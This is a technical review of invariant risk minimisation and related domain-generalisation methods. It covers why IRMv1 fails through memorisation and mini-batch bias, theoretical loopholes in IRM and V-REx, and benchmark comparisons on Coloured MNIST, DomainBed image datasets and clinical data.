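*Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* argues that memorisation is a main reason why IRM fails in large networks. Log loss can't fall below zero, so if a model has zero loss on every training image, no other classifier can improve on it in any training environment. The model then satisfies the IRM constraint exactly, whatever features it uses. It also minimises the IRMv1 objective, because the gradient is zero at the lowest possible loss. Log loss only approaches zero in practice, but the 99.99% example shows that the problem can arise before the loss reaches zero.

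The same paper tracked ERM networks with hidden layers of 64 to 1,024 units as they trained on 10,000 or 20,000 coloured digits. It recorded the invariance penalty and the share of test images whose predicted class changed when their colour did. Both rose at first, as the networks learned to use colour. The penalty later fell to almost zero while the share settled at 60–70%, so the penalty no longer reflected the networks' heavy reliance on colour. The penalty fell sooner with wider networks and with less data.

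The effect on accuracy is large. The paper trained networks of the usual width, 390 units, on progressively smaller samples of the usual 50,000 images:

| Method | 50,000 images | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale baseline | 72.5% | 69.5% | 67.0% | 64.2% |
| IRMv1 | 67.5% | 58.7% | 35.6% | 26.2% |
| V-REx | 69.1% | 63.4% | 43.2% | 32.6% |
| Bayesian IRM | 70.0% | 67.0% | 66.4% | 60.0% |
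| ERM | 10.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% | 21.0% |

Shape remains learnable with 5,000 images, since the greyscale baseline loses only about 8 points. IRMv1 loses 41 and ends close to ERM.

Smaller samples also make the two environments differ more by chance, and at a high penalty weight those differences favour constant output. Memorisation fits much better as the main problem, because accuracy fell far below 50%, whereas constant output would have moved it towards 50%. The warm-up may have made things worse, because a smaller training set takes less time to memorise, so a schedule that suits 50,000 images could start the penalty too late.

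Widening the network can also turn a successful IRM run into a failed one, even though bigger networks often help in ordinary supervised learning. With 10,000 images, V-REx scored 55.2% at 64 hidden units and 32.4% at 1,024. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* also found that nearly all the methods it tested got worse on Coloured MNIST when the hidden layers were wider than the usual 390 units.

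Would ordinary protection against overfitting be enough? *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* tried several strengths of the L2 penalty, also called weight decay, on IRMv1 with 10,000 images:

| Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 21.8% |
| 0.001 (default) | 86.4% | 35.6% |
| 0.01 | 65.3% | 49.8% |
| 0.1 | 50.5% | 50.4% |

The first two rows have training accuracies above 85%, so those networks had memorised some images. The strongest setting prevents memorisation, but the network learns almost nothing. Even the 49.8% in the third row isn't a success, because the 15.5-point gap between training and test accuracy implies that the network was about 21 points more accurate on images whose colour agreed with the label. Early stopping raised test accuracy to 41.9% at the default setting and 50.7% at the 0.01 setting.

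Bayesian IRM changes the penalty. It estimates a probability distribution over possible final layers, rather than a single best one, for each environment and for the pooled data. The penalty is how much better an environment's own distribution fits its data than the shared distribution does. This makes differences between environments easier to detect, because a single classifier can fit memorised data perfectly, while a distribution also covers classifiers that fit less well. With 10,000 images, Bayesian IRM reached 66.4% accuracy, almost as high as the greyscale baseline, and took about 1.5 times as long to train as IRMv1.

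Bayesian IRM helps mainly when data are scarce or the network is wide, and its advantage is much smaller with the full training set. It beat V-REx by less than a percentage point in its own paper, and in the small-batch runs of 2023 it scored 68.71% against V-REx's 68.42%.

### Why squaring a mini-batch gradient goes wrong

IRMv1 squares the gradient of the expected loss in an environment, but a program can only estimate that gradient from a sample. Let $g_i$ be the gradient for image $i$, let $g$ be its true average in the environment, and let $\hat g$ be the average over a batch of $b$ independent images. The estimate $\hat g$ is correct on average, but its square is not. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

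$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g^2]=g^2+\mathrm{Var}(\hat g)=g^2+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(g_i)}{b}.$$

The squared estimate is therefore too large by the sampling variance. For the shape-only predictor with log-odds $z$, the gradient is $z\sigma(z)$ when the label disagrees with the shape and $-z(1-\sigma(z))$ when it agrees. These values differ by $z$ and occur 25% and 75% of the time, so their variance is $0.1875z^2$, or 0.226 at 75% confidence. Dividing by 1,024 images per environment gives an excess of about 0.00022 in each. The small-batch runs of 2023 used a penalty weight of 1,000,000, at which the excess from both environments would add about 442 to the objective. A constant predictor with $z=0$ has no excess, so squaring favours constant output.

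A small-batch run with a squared gradient need not fail. At the same weight, the ridge between the constant predictor and the shape predictor is over 8,000 high, so a network that has crossed it during warm-up stays on the far side, only slightly less confident than it should be. But the excess grows as the batch shrinks, and by the formula above, it fills in the dip beyond the ridge completely at about 28 images per environment. Below that batch size, a high penalty weight pulls even a perfect shape predictor all the way back towards constant output.

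The remedy is to compute the gradient on two independent batches, A and B, and multiply the results:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g_A\,\hat g_B]=\mathbb{E}[\hat g_A]\;\mathbb{E}[\hat g_B]=g^2.$$

The errors in the two estimates are unrelated, so they cancel on average. The original IRM proposal gives this product as the estimator for mini-batches. The product removes the bias but is still noisy. With 1,024 images split into two halves, the product for the shape predictor has a standard deviation of about 0.00044, twice the bias it removes. About half of the estimates are negative, so a negative penalty in a training log is not a sign of a programming error.

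V-REx has the same bias, because chance differences between two mini-batch losses add to the variance it penalises. With two environments, the excess is $0.094z^2/b$ for the shape-only predictor. There is no ridge to keep confidence high, so a high penalty weight gradually shrinks the outputs. Accuracy can stay intact as long as the outputs have the correct signs, but the predicted probabilities become useless.

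### Two implementations of the same formula

The official Coloured MNIST code and DomainBed both train IRMv1 with Adam, an optimiser that scales each step using a running average of recent gradient sizes. They differ in almost every training detail related to the penalty.

| Detail | Official code | DomainBed |
|---|---|---|
| Images per environment and update | 25,000 | 64 by default |
| Penalty estimate | Square of one gradient | Product of the gradients from two halves of the batch |
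| Loss after warm-up | Divided by the penalty weight | Not rescaled |
| Adam when the penalty rises | Continues | Restarts |

The first two rows are related. With 25,000 images, the sampling variance is small, though a weight of 91,257 still makes it noticeable. With 64 images, it would be about 390 times larger, so DomainBed needs the product to correct for it. DomainBed's version of V-REx uses the plain variance of the mini-batch losses, without such a correction.

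Because of the division in the official code, the end of warm-up lowers the weight of the ordinary loss instead of raising the weight of the penalty. Both weights are 1 during warm-up. Afterwards, the penalty still has a weight of 1, but the ordinary loss has a weight of about 0.00001. The ratio between the two weights matches the formula, and the gradients stay in a similar range.

Adam scales its steps using a running average of past squared gradients. If the gradients suddenly grew by a factor of many thousands at the end of warm-up, this average would lag behind and the next few steps would be several times too large. The official code avoids the jump by rescaling. DomainBed allows the jump but restarts Adam, so old gradients no longer affect the step size and the first step is normal. Both solutions are reasonable, but they produce different step sizes after warm-up. In the official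 code, the large warm-up gradients keep later steps small, because Adam's average covers about 1,000 updates and only 311 remain. The same penalty weight and warm-up can therefore give different results in the two programs.

Dividing the loss by the penalty weight matters even more with plain gradient descent than with Adam, because it is then the same as dividing the learning rate by that weight. Without the division, every step after warm-up is about 91,000 times larger, and training will almost certainly fail.

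DomainBed also draws the warm-up length at random, between 1 and 10,000 updates on a logarithmic scale. In half of the draws, the warm-up is shorter than 100 updates, so at the default batch size the network has seen at most 6,400 images per environment when the penalty rises. Training lasts about 5,000 updates, so in roughly one draw in thirteen the penalty never rises. A search with 20 draws will usually include a few suitable warm-up lengths, but those same draws must also have a suitable penalty weight, learning rate and batch size.

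## When is the objective at fault and not the reproduction?

Some invariance experiments would fail even with flawless code, unlimited data and an optimiser that always finds the minimum. The IRMv1 penalty can be zero for a predictor that relies on colour, and the V-REx penalty can be zero for a predictor that ignores what causes the label. The standard Coloured MNIST task happens to avoid both problems, but changing the noise level or the mix of training images can introduce them. Anyone who changes the task and gets a poor result should therefore check that the intended predictor still minimises the objective before looking for a bug.

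### A zero penalty for a predictor that uses colour

The clearest example comes from *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, which replaces each image with two bits, one for shape and one for colour. Shape, colour and label are each −1 or +1, and the loss is half the squared difference between output and label. Because the model doesn't have to learn to recognise digits, any failure must come from the objective.

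With the standard rates, IRMv1 finds the shape-only predictor at a very large penalty weight. It no longer does so at the rates of ColoredMNIST-01, where label noise drops to 10% and colour disagrees with the label in 20% of cases in one training environment and 25% in the other. The "agree" and "disagree" columns show how strongly each solution follows shape when colour agrees or disagrees with it.

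| Solution | Agree | Disagree | Loss at 20% | Loss at 25% | Test loss at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large weight | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does and has a higher test loss. The outputs in the first row give a test loss of 0.30, so the published 0.28 is probably a slip, but correcting it doesn't change which method has the higher loss. Raising the penalty weight steadily increases both the reliance on colour and the test loss, because the solution moves smoothly from the ERM row towards the IRMv1 row.

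Full IRM would reject this predictor. It requires the classifier to do at least as well as every other function of the features in each training environment, and no classifier can, because the best output when shape and colour disagree is 0.38 in one environment and 0.50 in the other. IRMv1 tests only whether multiplying all outputs by one number would lower the loss. Its solution is slightly too confident when shape and colour agree and not confident enough when they disagree. Scaling the outputs up slightly would lower the loss where they disagree and raise it by the same amount where they agree, so the gradient is zero.

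Léon Bottou, one of the authors of IRM, worked out exactly when this happens. Write the predictor as $w_1X_1+w_2X_2$, with $X_1$ for shape and $X_2$ for colour. Let $a$ be 1 minus twice the label-noise rate, and $b_e$ be 1 minus twice the colour-disagreement rate in environment $e$. The gradient that IRMv1 squares is

$$g_e=w_1^2+w_2^2+2w_1w_2\,a\,b_e-w_1a-w_2b_e.$$

It can vanish in two environments only if the terms containing $b_e$ cancel, which requires $2w_1w_2a=w_2$. Either $w_2=0$, which means the predictor ignores colour, or $w_1=1/(2a)$. In the second case the remaining terms give

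$$w_2=\pm\sqrt{\tfrac12-\tfrac{1}{4a^2}}.$$

This is real and nonzero only when $a^2>\tfrac12$, so label noise has to be below about 14.6% (or above 85.4%). At 10% noise, the solution puts 0.33 on colour, compared with 0.25 for ERM. More training environments don't help, because if the terms cancel at one colour rate, they cancel at all of them. In this example, IRMv1 gives the same predictor however many environments are added, as long as colour disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time in each.

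With log loss, the usual choice for classification, the cutoff is about 7.7%, so training on ColoredMNIST-01 avoids this flaw. The flaw returns at 5% noise with colour rates of 10% and 20%. The outputs the 2021 paper lists for that case imply a log loss of 0.52 in the reversed environment, compared with 0.44 for ERM and 0.20 for shape alone.

An accuracy table would not show this, because colour here affects how confident IRMv1 and ERM are but not which class they predict. A reader who sees poor accuracy on such a task has to look for another cause, such as collapse or memorisation.

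Trained networks only partly follow the theory. In the 2021 paper, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss when the original architecture was trained on this changed task, although in theory IRMv1 should do worse. The failure was clearer in a network that processed shape and colour in separate branches, and clearest when colour was the stable clue and shape changed. So the flaw also exists in trained networks, but a typical run doesn't reach the exact minimum where it is worst.

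In this example, the false solution has losses of 0.151 and 0.167 in the two training environments, so V-REx's equal-loss condition rules it out. Equal losses with $w_2\neq0$ would need $w_1=1/a$, twice the value that IRMv1 needs. A model that satisfies both the IRMv1 and equal-loss conditions must therefore ignore colour, at least among predictors of this linear form.

### When full IRM picks the wrong stable feature

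Training full IRM would close the loophole, but no one knows how to do it. The 2021 paper suggests accepting a classifier that is nearly optimal in each environment, and leaves a practical version of this as an open problem. Because several features can be stable across environments, even a perfect version could result in a classifier that relies on the wrong ones.

The paper constructs two features that each take the values −1, 0 and +1. In every environment, the average label given either feature is 0.3 times that feature's value, so both pass the IRM test. The first feature is zero a third of the time in every environment, and its loss is always 0.47. The second is zero more often in some environments than in others, and its loss ranges from below 0.47 to almost 0.50, the loss of a constant prediction. If the second feature is rarely zero in the training environments, IRM selects it, even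 though it may be useless in later ones. Requiring equal losses across environments would have ruled it out here.

Equal losses are not always the better principle, as the case of varying label noise below shows.

### How many environments does IRM need?

Colour is a single spurious feature, and photographs probably contain hundreds. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses what this means for IRM. In its model, the label shifts the means of two groups of normally distributed features. The shift is the same in every environment for the invariant features and differs between environments for the spurious features. IRM receives only a mixture of all the features, but has unlimited data.

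If the mixture is linear, IRM recovers the ideal invariant predictor when there are more training environments than spurious features. With the same number or fewer, its solution relies on spurious features, and some predictor that uses only spurious features has a lower training loss than the ideal one.

For example, suppose two spurious features each have variance 1, and their averages are (2, 1) times the label in one environment and (1, 2) times the label in the other. Each feature is unstable, but their sum has an average of 3 times the label and a variance of 2 in both environments, so it satisfies IRM's invariance condition. The sum predicts the label correctly 98% of the time, while an invariant feature with an average equal to the label and a variance of 1 does so 84% of the time. In a new environment where the averages are (−2, −1) times the label, the sum is right less than 2%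 of the time.

If a third training environment had feature averages of (1, 1), the sum would no longer look invariant, because its average there is only 2. Each added environment gives one more equation that a combination of spurious features must satisfy to look invariant, but each added spurious feature makes the equations easier to satisfy by providing one more coefficient to adjust.

Arjovsky and colleagues anticipated this objection. Their guarantee for linear models requires a number of environments that grows with the number of parameters in the representation, but they called it pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. They suspected that in these problems only the invariant representation could give matching predictions in two different environments. This is correct for the two-bit task, where any two distinct environments determine the full set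 of invariant predictors. But Rosenfeld and colleagues proved a threshold that is exact for their model, so success with two environments on Coloured MNIST is weak evidence that two are enough for data with many spurious features.

"The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" proves that, for nonlinear models, a predictor can nearly minimise the penalised IRM objective and behave almost exactly like the ideal invariant predictor on training data, yet match ERM on nearly all inputs from a sufficiently different environment. If the spurious correlations reverse in that environment, the predictor's accuracy is close to zero.

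Such a predictor uses invariant features inside the regions that the training environments occupy and the ERM rule everywhere else. In high dimensions, nearly all the data from an environment lie in a thin region around its average, so training points almost never fall where the predictor uses the ERM rule. Using that rule therefore adds almost nothing to the loss or the penalty.

This existence proof doesn't show that gradient descent would find the switch. The same problem affects any objective computed from training data, because such an objective cannot measure what a flexible model does away from that data. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to REx and similar methods. The standard Coloured MNIST task leaves little room for a switch of this kind, because red and green versions of both digit classes occur in training and the reversed environment only changes their proportions.

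Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2021) reached a related conclusion by studying sample size. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reports their argument that IRM can have an advantage over ERM only if the training environments overlap substantially. They also bounded the number of samples that a version of IRM, whose constraints need to hold only approximately, needs to get close to its result with unlimited data.

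### How different must the training environments be?

Overlap alone is not enough, because the spurious correlation also has to change visibly. The worked example with log loss shows how visibly. Take the predictor that follows colour with 85% confidence, and let the disagreement rates be $0.15-\delta$ and $0.15+\delta$. Its gradients are then $\pm1.735\,\delta$, and the shape predictor has the lower IRMv1 objective once the penalty weight exceeds about

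$$\frac{0.279}{2\,(1.735\,\delta)^2}\approx\frac{0.046}{\delta^2}.$$

The method needs a penalty weight of 19 when the two environments have the usual rates of 10% and 20%, and about 460 when the rates are 14% and 16%. Halving the gap between environments quadruples the weight needed.

A very strong correlation makes this harder because the rates can't differ as much. If colour disagrees with the label in 1% of cases in one environment and 2% in the other, the rate still doubles, but the required weight is about 1,100. The colour predictor has a bigger advantage in ordinary loss, and its confidence is off by only half a percentage point in each environment.

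The penalty weight also has an upper limit. With 25,000 images per environment, chance differences in label noise typically make a model with constant output score better than one that uses shape once the weight passes roughly 30,000. That limit falls in proportion to the number of images, so with 250 per environment it is about 300. This is below the 460 needed for rates of 14% and 16%, so no penalty weight works in this simple comparison. A reproduction that uses less data or more similar environments can therefore fail at every penalty weight.

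### REx when label noise varies

A linear model with one cause and one effect of the target is enough to show both the strength and the weakness of equal losses. Let $Y=X_1+\varepsilon$ and $X_2=Y+\eta$, where $X_1$ has variance 1 and the independent noise terms $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ have variances $\sigma^2$ and $\tau^2$. A predictor $c_1X_1+c_2X_2$ has the mean squared error

$$R=(1-c_1-c_2)^2+(1-c_2)^2\sigma^2+c_2^2\tau^2.$$

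First let only $\tau^2$, the noise in the spurious feature, vary between environments. The losses can be equal only if the coefficient of $\tau^2$ is zero, so $c_2=0$. Minimising the remaining loss gives $c_1=1$, which is the causal predictor.

Now suppose only the label noise $\sigma^2$ varies across environments. Equal losses require $(1-c_2)^2=0$, so $c_2=1$, and minimising the remaining loss gives $c_1=0$. The solution ignores the cause and uses the effect $X_2$ as its prediction. Because $X_2$ contains the label, including its noise, this predictor has the same error in every environment, while the causal predictor's error changes with $\sigma^2$.

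In the table, $\tau^2=2$ in both training environments, and $\sigma^2$ is 1 in one and 2 in the other. In the last column, $\tau^2$ rises to 20 at test and $\sigma^2$ is 1.5.

| Predictor | Loss, $\sigma^2=1$ | Loss, $\sigma^2=2$ | Variance of losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause only | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| ERM ($0.57X_1+0.43X_2$) | 0.69 | 1.02 | 0.03 | 4.2 |
| Effect only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 20 |

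V-REx gives the ERM solution when the penalty weight is zero and moves away from the correct solution as the weight rises. The coefficient on $X_2$ increases from 0.43 at a weight of zero to 0.67 at 100 and 0.91 at 10,000. Better optimisation would only bring it closer to the wrong answer. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports poor results for such cases on linear tasks from the original IRM work.

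IRM avoids this problem in this example because the best slope on $X_1$ is 1 whatever the noise, while the best slope on $X_2$ changes with $\sigma^2$. But this advantage depends on the kind of noise. If Coloured MNIST flipped 10% of the labels in one environment and 30% in the other, the correct confidence in a prediction based on shape would differ between the two, so shape would fail the IRM test as well as the equal-loss test.

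The guarantees for REx are consistent with this because they assume that the target's mechanism never changes. One theorem in the REx paper covers linear models in which the environments include three different interventions on every input, each fixing the input at a chosen value. If a predictor has the wrong coefficient on some input, an intervention leaves its loss unchanged only if the chosen value solves a quadratic equation. A quadratic has at most two solutions, so three values are enough to expose the error.

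A partial fix is to equalise the improvement over a constant predictor across environments, instead of the raw loss. In the linear example, the causal predictor improves on the constant by exactly 1 in both environments, while the improvement from $X_2$ changes with $\sigma^2$, so only the causal predictor passes. This doesn't work with flipped labels, because more label noise also reduces how much a shape-based predictor can improve on a constant.

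### Why IRM failed under covariate shift

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports the opposite case, in which REx succeeds and IRM fails, on three harder variants of Coloured MNIST. These variants add covariate shift, a change in how often different inputs appear. The first changes the share of the digits 0 to 4. The second removes 0 and 5, then changes the share of the digits 1, 2, 6 and 7. The third splits red and green into two versions each and changes how often each version appears. A number $p$ between 0 and 0.5 sets the imbalance, and at $p=0$ the training environments have no inputs in common.

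With the 2019 settings, V-REx beat IRM in all three variants. Bad settings are unlikely to explain this, because in the search over 340 random combinations described earlier, IRM never beat 50% at small $p$, while V-REx did so in 2.0% of runs with colour imbalance (at $p=0.2$) and up to 23.7% in the other variants (at $p=0.1$). Even 2.0% is about seven successes against none for IRM, which is unlikely to be chance, though a success only means doing better than random guessing.

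The paper attributes IRM's failure to its insensitivity to covariate shift. For colour imbalance, a calculation gives a more specific reason. If one version of each colour makes up 80% of the images in the environment with 10% disagreement and 20% in the environment with 20% disagreement, the version indicates which environment an image probably came from. A predictor that follows colour with about 92% confidence for the first version and 73% for the second has an IRMv1 gradient of zero in both environments. Its summed log loss is 0.87, compared with 1.125 for the shape predictor. The colour predictor therefore has the lower IRMv1 objective at every penalty weight, so no choice of weight could have made the shape predictor the minimum.

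V-REx does not have this loophole, because it penalises differences in loss between training environments, and the same predictor has losses of 0.34 and 0.53. A predictor that uses shape has a lower V-REx objective once the penalty weight exceeds about 31. The argument also applies to digit imbalance, where the digit gives the hint. Class imbalance also changes how common each label is, so the calculation doesn't apply directly.

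Even V-REx failed in most of its runs. Its objective has the right minimum, at least with colour imbalance, so the failures there probably come from settings and training. Failures caused by the objective also occur in the same experiment.

### Following thirteen methods as the penalty grows

In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang, He and Cui (2026) tried to predict, from the formula for each method's objective alone, how strongly a model uses a feature as the penalty weight rises. They adapted Landau theory from physics, which expands a magnet's energy in powers of its magnetisation to explain how the magnet loses that magnetisation at a critical temperature. In their version, the training objective replaces the energy, and the strength with which a model uses a feature replaces the magnetisation.

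In their simplest model, the coefficient on a feature is the product of two trained parameters. A penalty that is quadratic in those parameters can hold them at zero, so it removes the feature completely at a finite penalty weight. A quartic penalty is too flat near zero to do this and only shrinks the coefficient. The size of the trained coefficient is

$$|k|=\frac{\max\!\big(0,\ s-\sqrt{\mu(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma)}\big)}{m+\lambda_4\gamma},$$

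where $s$ is the strength of the feature's link with the label, $\mu$ the weight decay, $m$ the curvature of the ordinary loss and $\gamma$ the feature's sensitivity to the environment. The weights of the quadratic and quartic penalties are $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_4$. With $s=0.5$, $\mu=0.2$, $m=2.25$ and $\gamma=1$, the coefficient without a penalty is 0.13. A quadratic penalty removes it at a weight of 1.05. A quartic penalty of the same weight only reduces it to 0.09, and even at 100 it leaves 0.003.

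Methods that match average features across environments have a quadratic term, so the theory predicts they can remove a spurious feature outright. V-REx and Fishr have mainly quartic terms and should shrink it gradually. IRMv1 also starts with a quartic term, but its higher-order terms have mixed signs, so its path may reverse direction or drop sharply. Worst-case training should leave some of the spurious feature in place, which fits its 22.3% on Coloured MNIST.

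The expansions also help explain why IRMv1 needs a warm-up. For a weakly used feature, the IRMv1 penalty is proportional to the average squared strength of the feature's link with the label, while the V-REx penalty is proportional to the variance of that strength between environments (if the constant predictor's loss is the same in each). A perfectly stable feature has zero variance but a large average square, so the IRMv1 penalty discourages learning it from scratch.

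If the constant predictor's loss differs between environments, the V-REx objective has an extra quadratic term. This term favours using any feature whose link with the label is stronger where the constant predictor does worse. $X_2$ is such a feature in the example with varying label noise, so the Landau analysis is a second way to derive the same failure.

Wang and colleagues first tested the predictions in models small enough to calculate. Features first appeared almost exactly where the theory predicted. In the test of the penalty weights at which features vanish, 28 of 52 settings passed the quality checks, and the published plot shows 20 of those. In small neural networks, the general patterns still appeared, but not at the predicted penalty weights.

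The final test used MNIST digits, split into two classes as usual, with 25% label noise and a bright corner marker instead of colour. The marker agreed with the label about 83% to 87% of the time across four training environments and 15% of the time at test. Wang and colleagues measured how much adding the marker changed the output, relative to an unpenalised network. They also measured AUC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect digit reading gives 0.75 on the noisy test labels.

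| Training digits | Method | Penalty weight | Marker effect | AUC, clean digit labels | AUC, reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same in every environment | ERM | 0 | 1 | 0.977 | 0.215 |
| Same in every environment | V-REx | 30,000 | 0.006 | 0.974 | 0.735 |
| Same in every environment | Fishr | 30,000,000 | 0.008 | 0.978 | 0.735 |
| Different in each | ERM | 0 | 1 | 0.977 | 0.217 |
| Different in each | V-REx | 1,000 | 0.088 | 0.961 | 0.545 |
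| Different in each | Fishr | 10,000,000 | 0.013 | 0.914 | 0.543 |

When all environments contain the same digits with the same flipped labels, V-REx and Fishr come close to the best achievable accuracy. When each environment has its own digits, as in the original Coloured MNIST, they do only slightly better than guessing. The penalty then also acts on chance differences between the digits, which damages the stable feature along with the marker. The second setting also has only a quarter as many images per environment, so the comparison can't separate the effect of using different digits from the effect of having fewer images. Either way, reusing digits across environments makes these objectives look much more dependable than they are on separate data.

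IRM lost digit information earlier than V-REx did, which agrees with the theory but is weak evidence for it. Every run applied the full penalty from the first update and squared a gradient estimated from only 128 images per environment. Both choices are known to push IRMv1 towards constant output, so the early loss of digit information on MNIST may be due as much to these training choices as to the shape of the objective.

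## Do the gains carry over to photographs, text and medical data?

The gains mostly don't carry over. With equal tuning, IRM and V-REx have done no better than ERM on photographs, and their gains on hospital records and text have been small and unreliable. The reason is less clear. The penalties may be too weak for real data, or the test sets may contain no spurious feature whose relation to the label reverses, which would leave the penalties little to correct. Another possibility is that the networks are already robust, because they usually start from weights trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

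### Photographs

DomainBed contains five datasets of ordinary images. PACS has seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and each style is one environment. VLCS combines photographs from four older collections. Office-Home has 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles, and DomainNet has 345 kinds of object in six styles. Terra Incognita has photographs of wild animals taken at four locations.

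Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz started each network from ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and trained it further on these datasets. The July 2020 version of their paper tested IRM but not V-REx, while the 2021 version compared fourteen methods, including both. The table gives the 2021 accuracies under training-environment validation. It includes CORAL because that method had the best overall average. CORAL matches the means and covariances of a network's features across environments.

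| Method | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Mean of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.5% | 85.5% | 66.5% | 46.1% | 40.9% | 63.3% |
| IRM | 78.5% | 83.5% | 64.3% | 47.6% | 33.9% | 61.6% |
| V-REx | 78.3% | 84.9% | 66.4% | 46.4% | 33.6% | 61.9% |
| CORAL | 78.8% | 86.2% | 68.7% | 47.6% | 41.5% | 64.6% |

IRM and V-REx trail ERM mainly because of DomainNet, where both are about 7 points behind and have standard errors of almost 3 points. On the other four datasets, ERM averages 68.9%, V-REx 69.0% and IRM 68.5%.

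A tie with ERM is weak evidence about whether the penalty works, because validation may pick settings under which the method behaves like ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that most of the methods have such settings. Validation probably picked one of these for IRM on Coloured MNIST.

Oracle selection, which uses test labels to choose the model, made IRM work on Coloured MNIST, but here it doesn't put IRM or V-REx ahead of ERM on average. ERM averages 65.0% over the five datasets, V-REx 62.5% and IRM 60.6%. Leaving out DomainNet narrows the gaps but doesn't change the order. So the selection rule probably doesn't explain why these two methods don't beat ERM on photographs.

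The study's best-known conclusion, that no method beat ERM by more than one point, is based on an average over seven datasets. ERM and CORAL score the same on two of them, both MNIST variants. On the other five image datasets, CORAL leads ERM by 1.3 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no statistically significant improvement over ERM, but they recommend both CORAL and ERM, and they say their negative result applies only to their own setting.

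### One baseline, many values

Papers often print the ERM score on PACS as if it were a fixed property of the dataset. It varies by almost 8 points with the network and the selection rule, even when the whole network is trained:

| Experiment | Network | Model selection | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainBed, July 2020 | ResNet-50 | Training environments | 85.7% | 84.4% | Not tested |
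| DomainBed, 2021 | ResNet-50 | Training environments | 85.5% | 83.5% | 84.9% |
| DomainBed, 2021 | ResNet-50 | Leave-one-out | 83.0% | 81.5% | 81.3% |
| DomainBed, 2021 | ResNet-50 | Oracle | 86.7% | 84.5% | 87.2% |
| DomainBed, 2021 | ResNet-18 | Training environments | 79.1% | Not tested | Not tested |

Replacing ResNet-50 with the smaller ResNet-18 lowers ERM's score by 6.4 points, and leave-one-out selection lowers it by 2.5. Neither IRM nor V-REx beats ERM by more than 0.5 points in any row of this table. A paper that tests a new method on ResNet-50 but copies its ERM score from a ResNet-18 paper could therefore report a 6-point gain even if the method has no effect.

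Comparing methods under different selection rules has a similar effect. V-REx with oracle selection is 1.7 points ahead of ERM with ordinary validation. The lead falls to 0.5 points when both use oracle selection, and V-REx is 0.6 points behind when both use ordinary validation.

Using a copied score can change the ranking of methods, even when the score comes from the same testbed. In the REx paper, V-REx scored 85.8% on PACS, just above the 85.7% for ERM, which was copied from the July 2020 version of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's paper. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran both methods themselves for the 2021 version, V-REx scored lower than ERM. Chance could explain both gaps, so neither is a good basis for ranking the methods.

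A larger discrepancy concerns RSC, a method that, during training, hides the features a network relies on most. Its original paper reported 87.8% on PACS, 2.3 points above DomainBed's ERM. Under equal conditions in DomainBed, RSC scored 85.2%, slightly below ERM, which suggests no benefit.

Copying baseline scores also gives the new method more attempts than the baseline. Suppose researchers try five versions of a method that is exactly as good as ERM, and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of the five will on average score about 0.6 points above ERM's true accuracy. A copied baseline is not rerun, and its score can stay in use for years. In 2026, for example, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim reprinted DomainBed averages from 2021.

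### Hospital records and chest X-rays

The need for invariance is more realistic in medical data, where a model trained in some hospitals has to work in others. In earlier tests on WILDS, a benchmark built from real-world data, IRM and CORAL were both more than 10 percentage points less accurate than ERM at identifying tumours in tissue images.

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, compared eight methods on two medical tasks. The first was to use data from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether they would die in hospital. The network was trained on records from three regions of the United States and tested on records from the South. The second task was to detect diseases in chest X-rays with a network pre-trained on ImageNet. The training images came from two American datasets and the test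 images from a hospital outside the country.

They also altered the intensive-care data to create spurious features. In one version, which has the same design as Coloured MNIST, each patient's record included a copy of the outcome that was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions and for 90% in the test region. In another version, they removed patients until death was far more common among men than among women in the training regions, and the reverse in the test region.

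The scores below are AUCs, for which guessing gives 0.5. Unless the row says otherwise, the rule selected models on the training environments.

| Task | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, unaltered | 0.879 | 0.870 | 0.873 |
| Chest X-rays, eight findings | 0.862 | 0.857 | 0.846 |
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia only | 0.718 | 0.711 | 0.719 |
| Intensive care, copied outcome | 0.305 | 0.347 | 0.349 |
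| Intensive care, copied outcome, selection on an intermediate environment | 0.678 | 0.733 | 0.612 |
| Intensive care, reversed link with sex | 0.766 | 0.760 | 0.757 |

We can't judge from the first row whether the penalties work. A network trained on patients from the South scored 0.852 there, lower than ERM trained on the other regions, so the South is probably not out-of-distribution, as Zhang and colleagues conclude. The X-rays do involve a real shift, since a network trained at the test hospital scored 0.894 on the eight findings, but IRM and V-REx still did not beat ERM.

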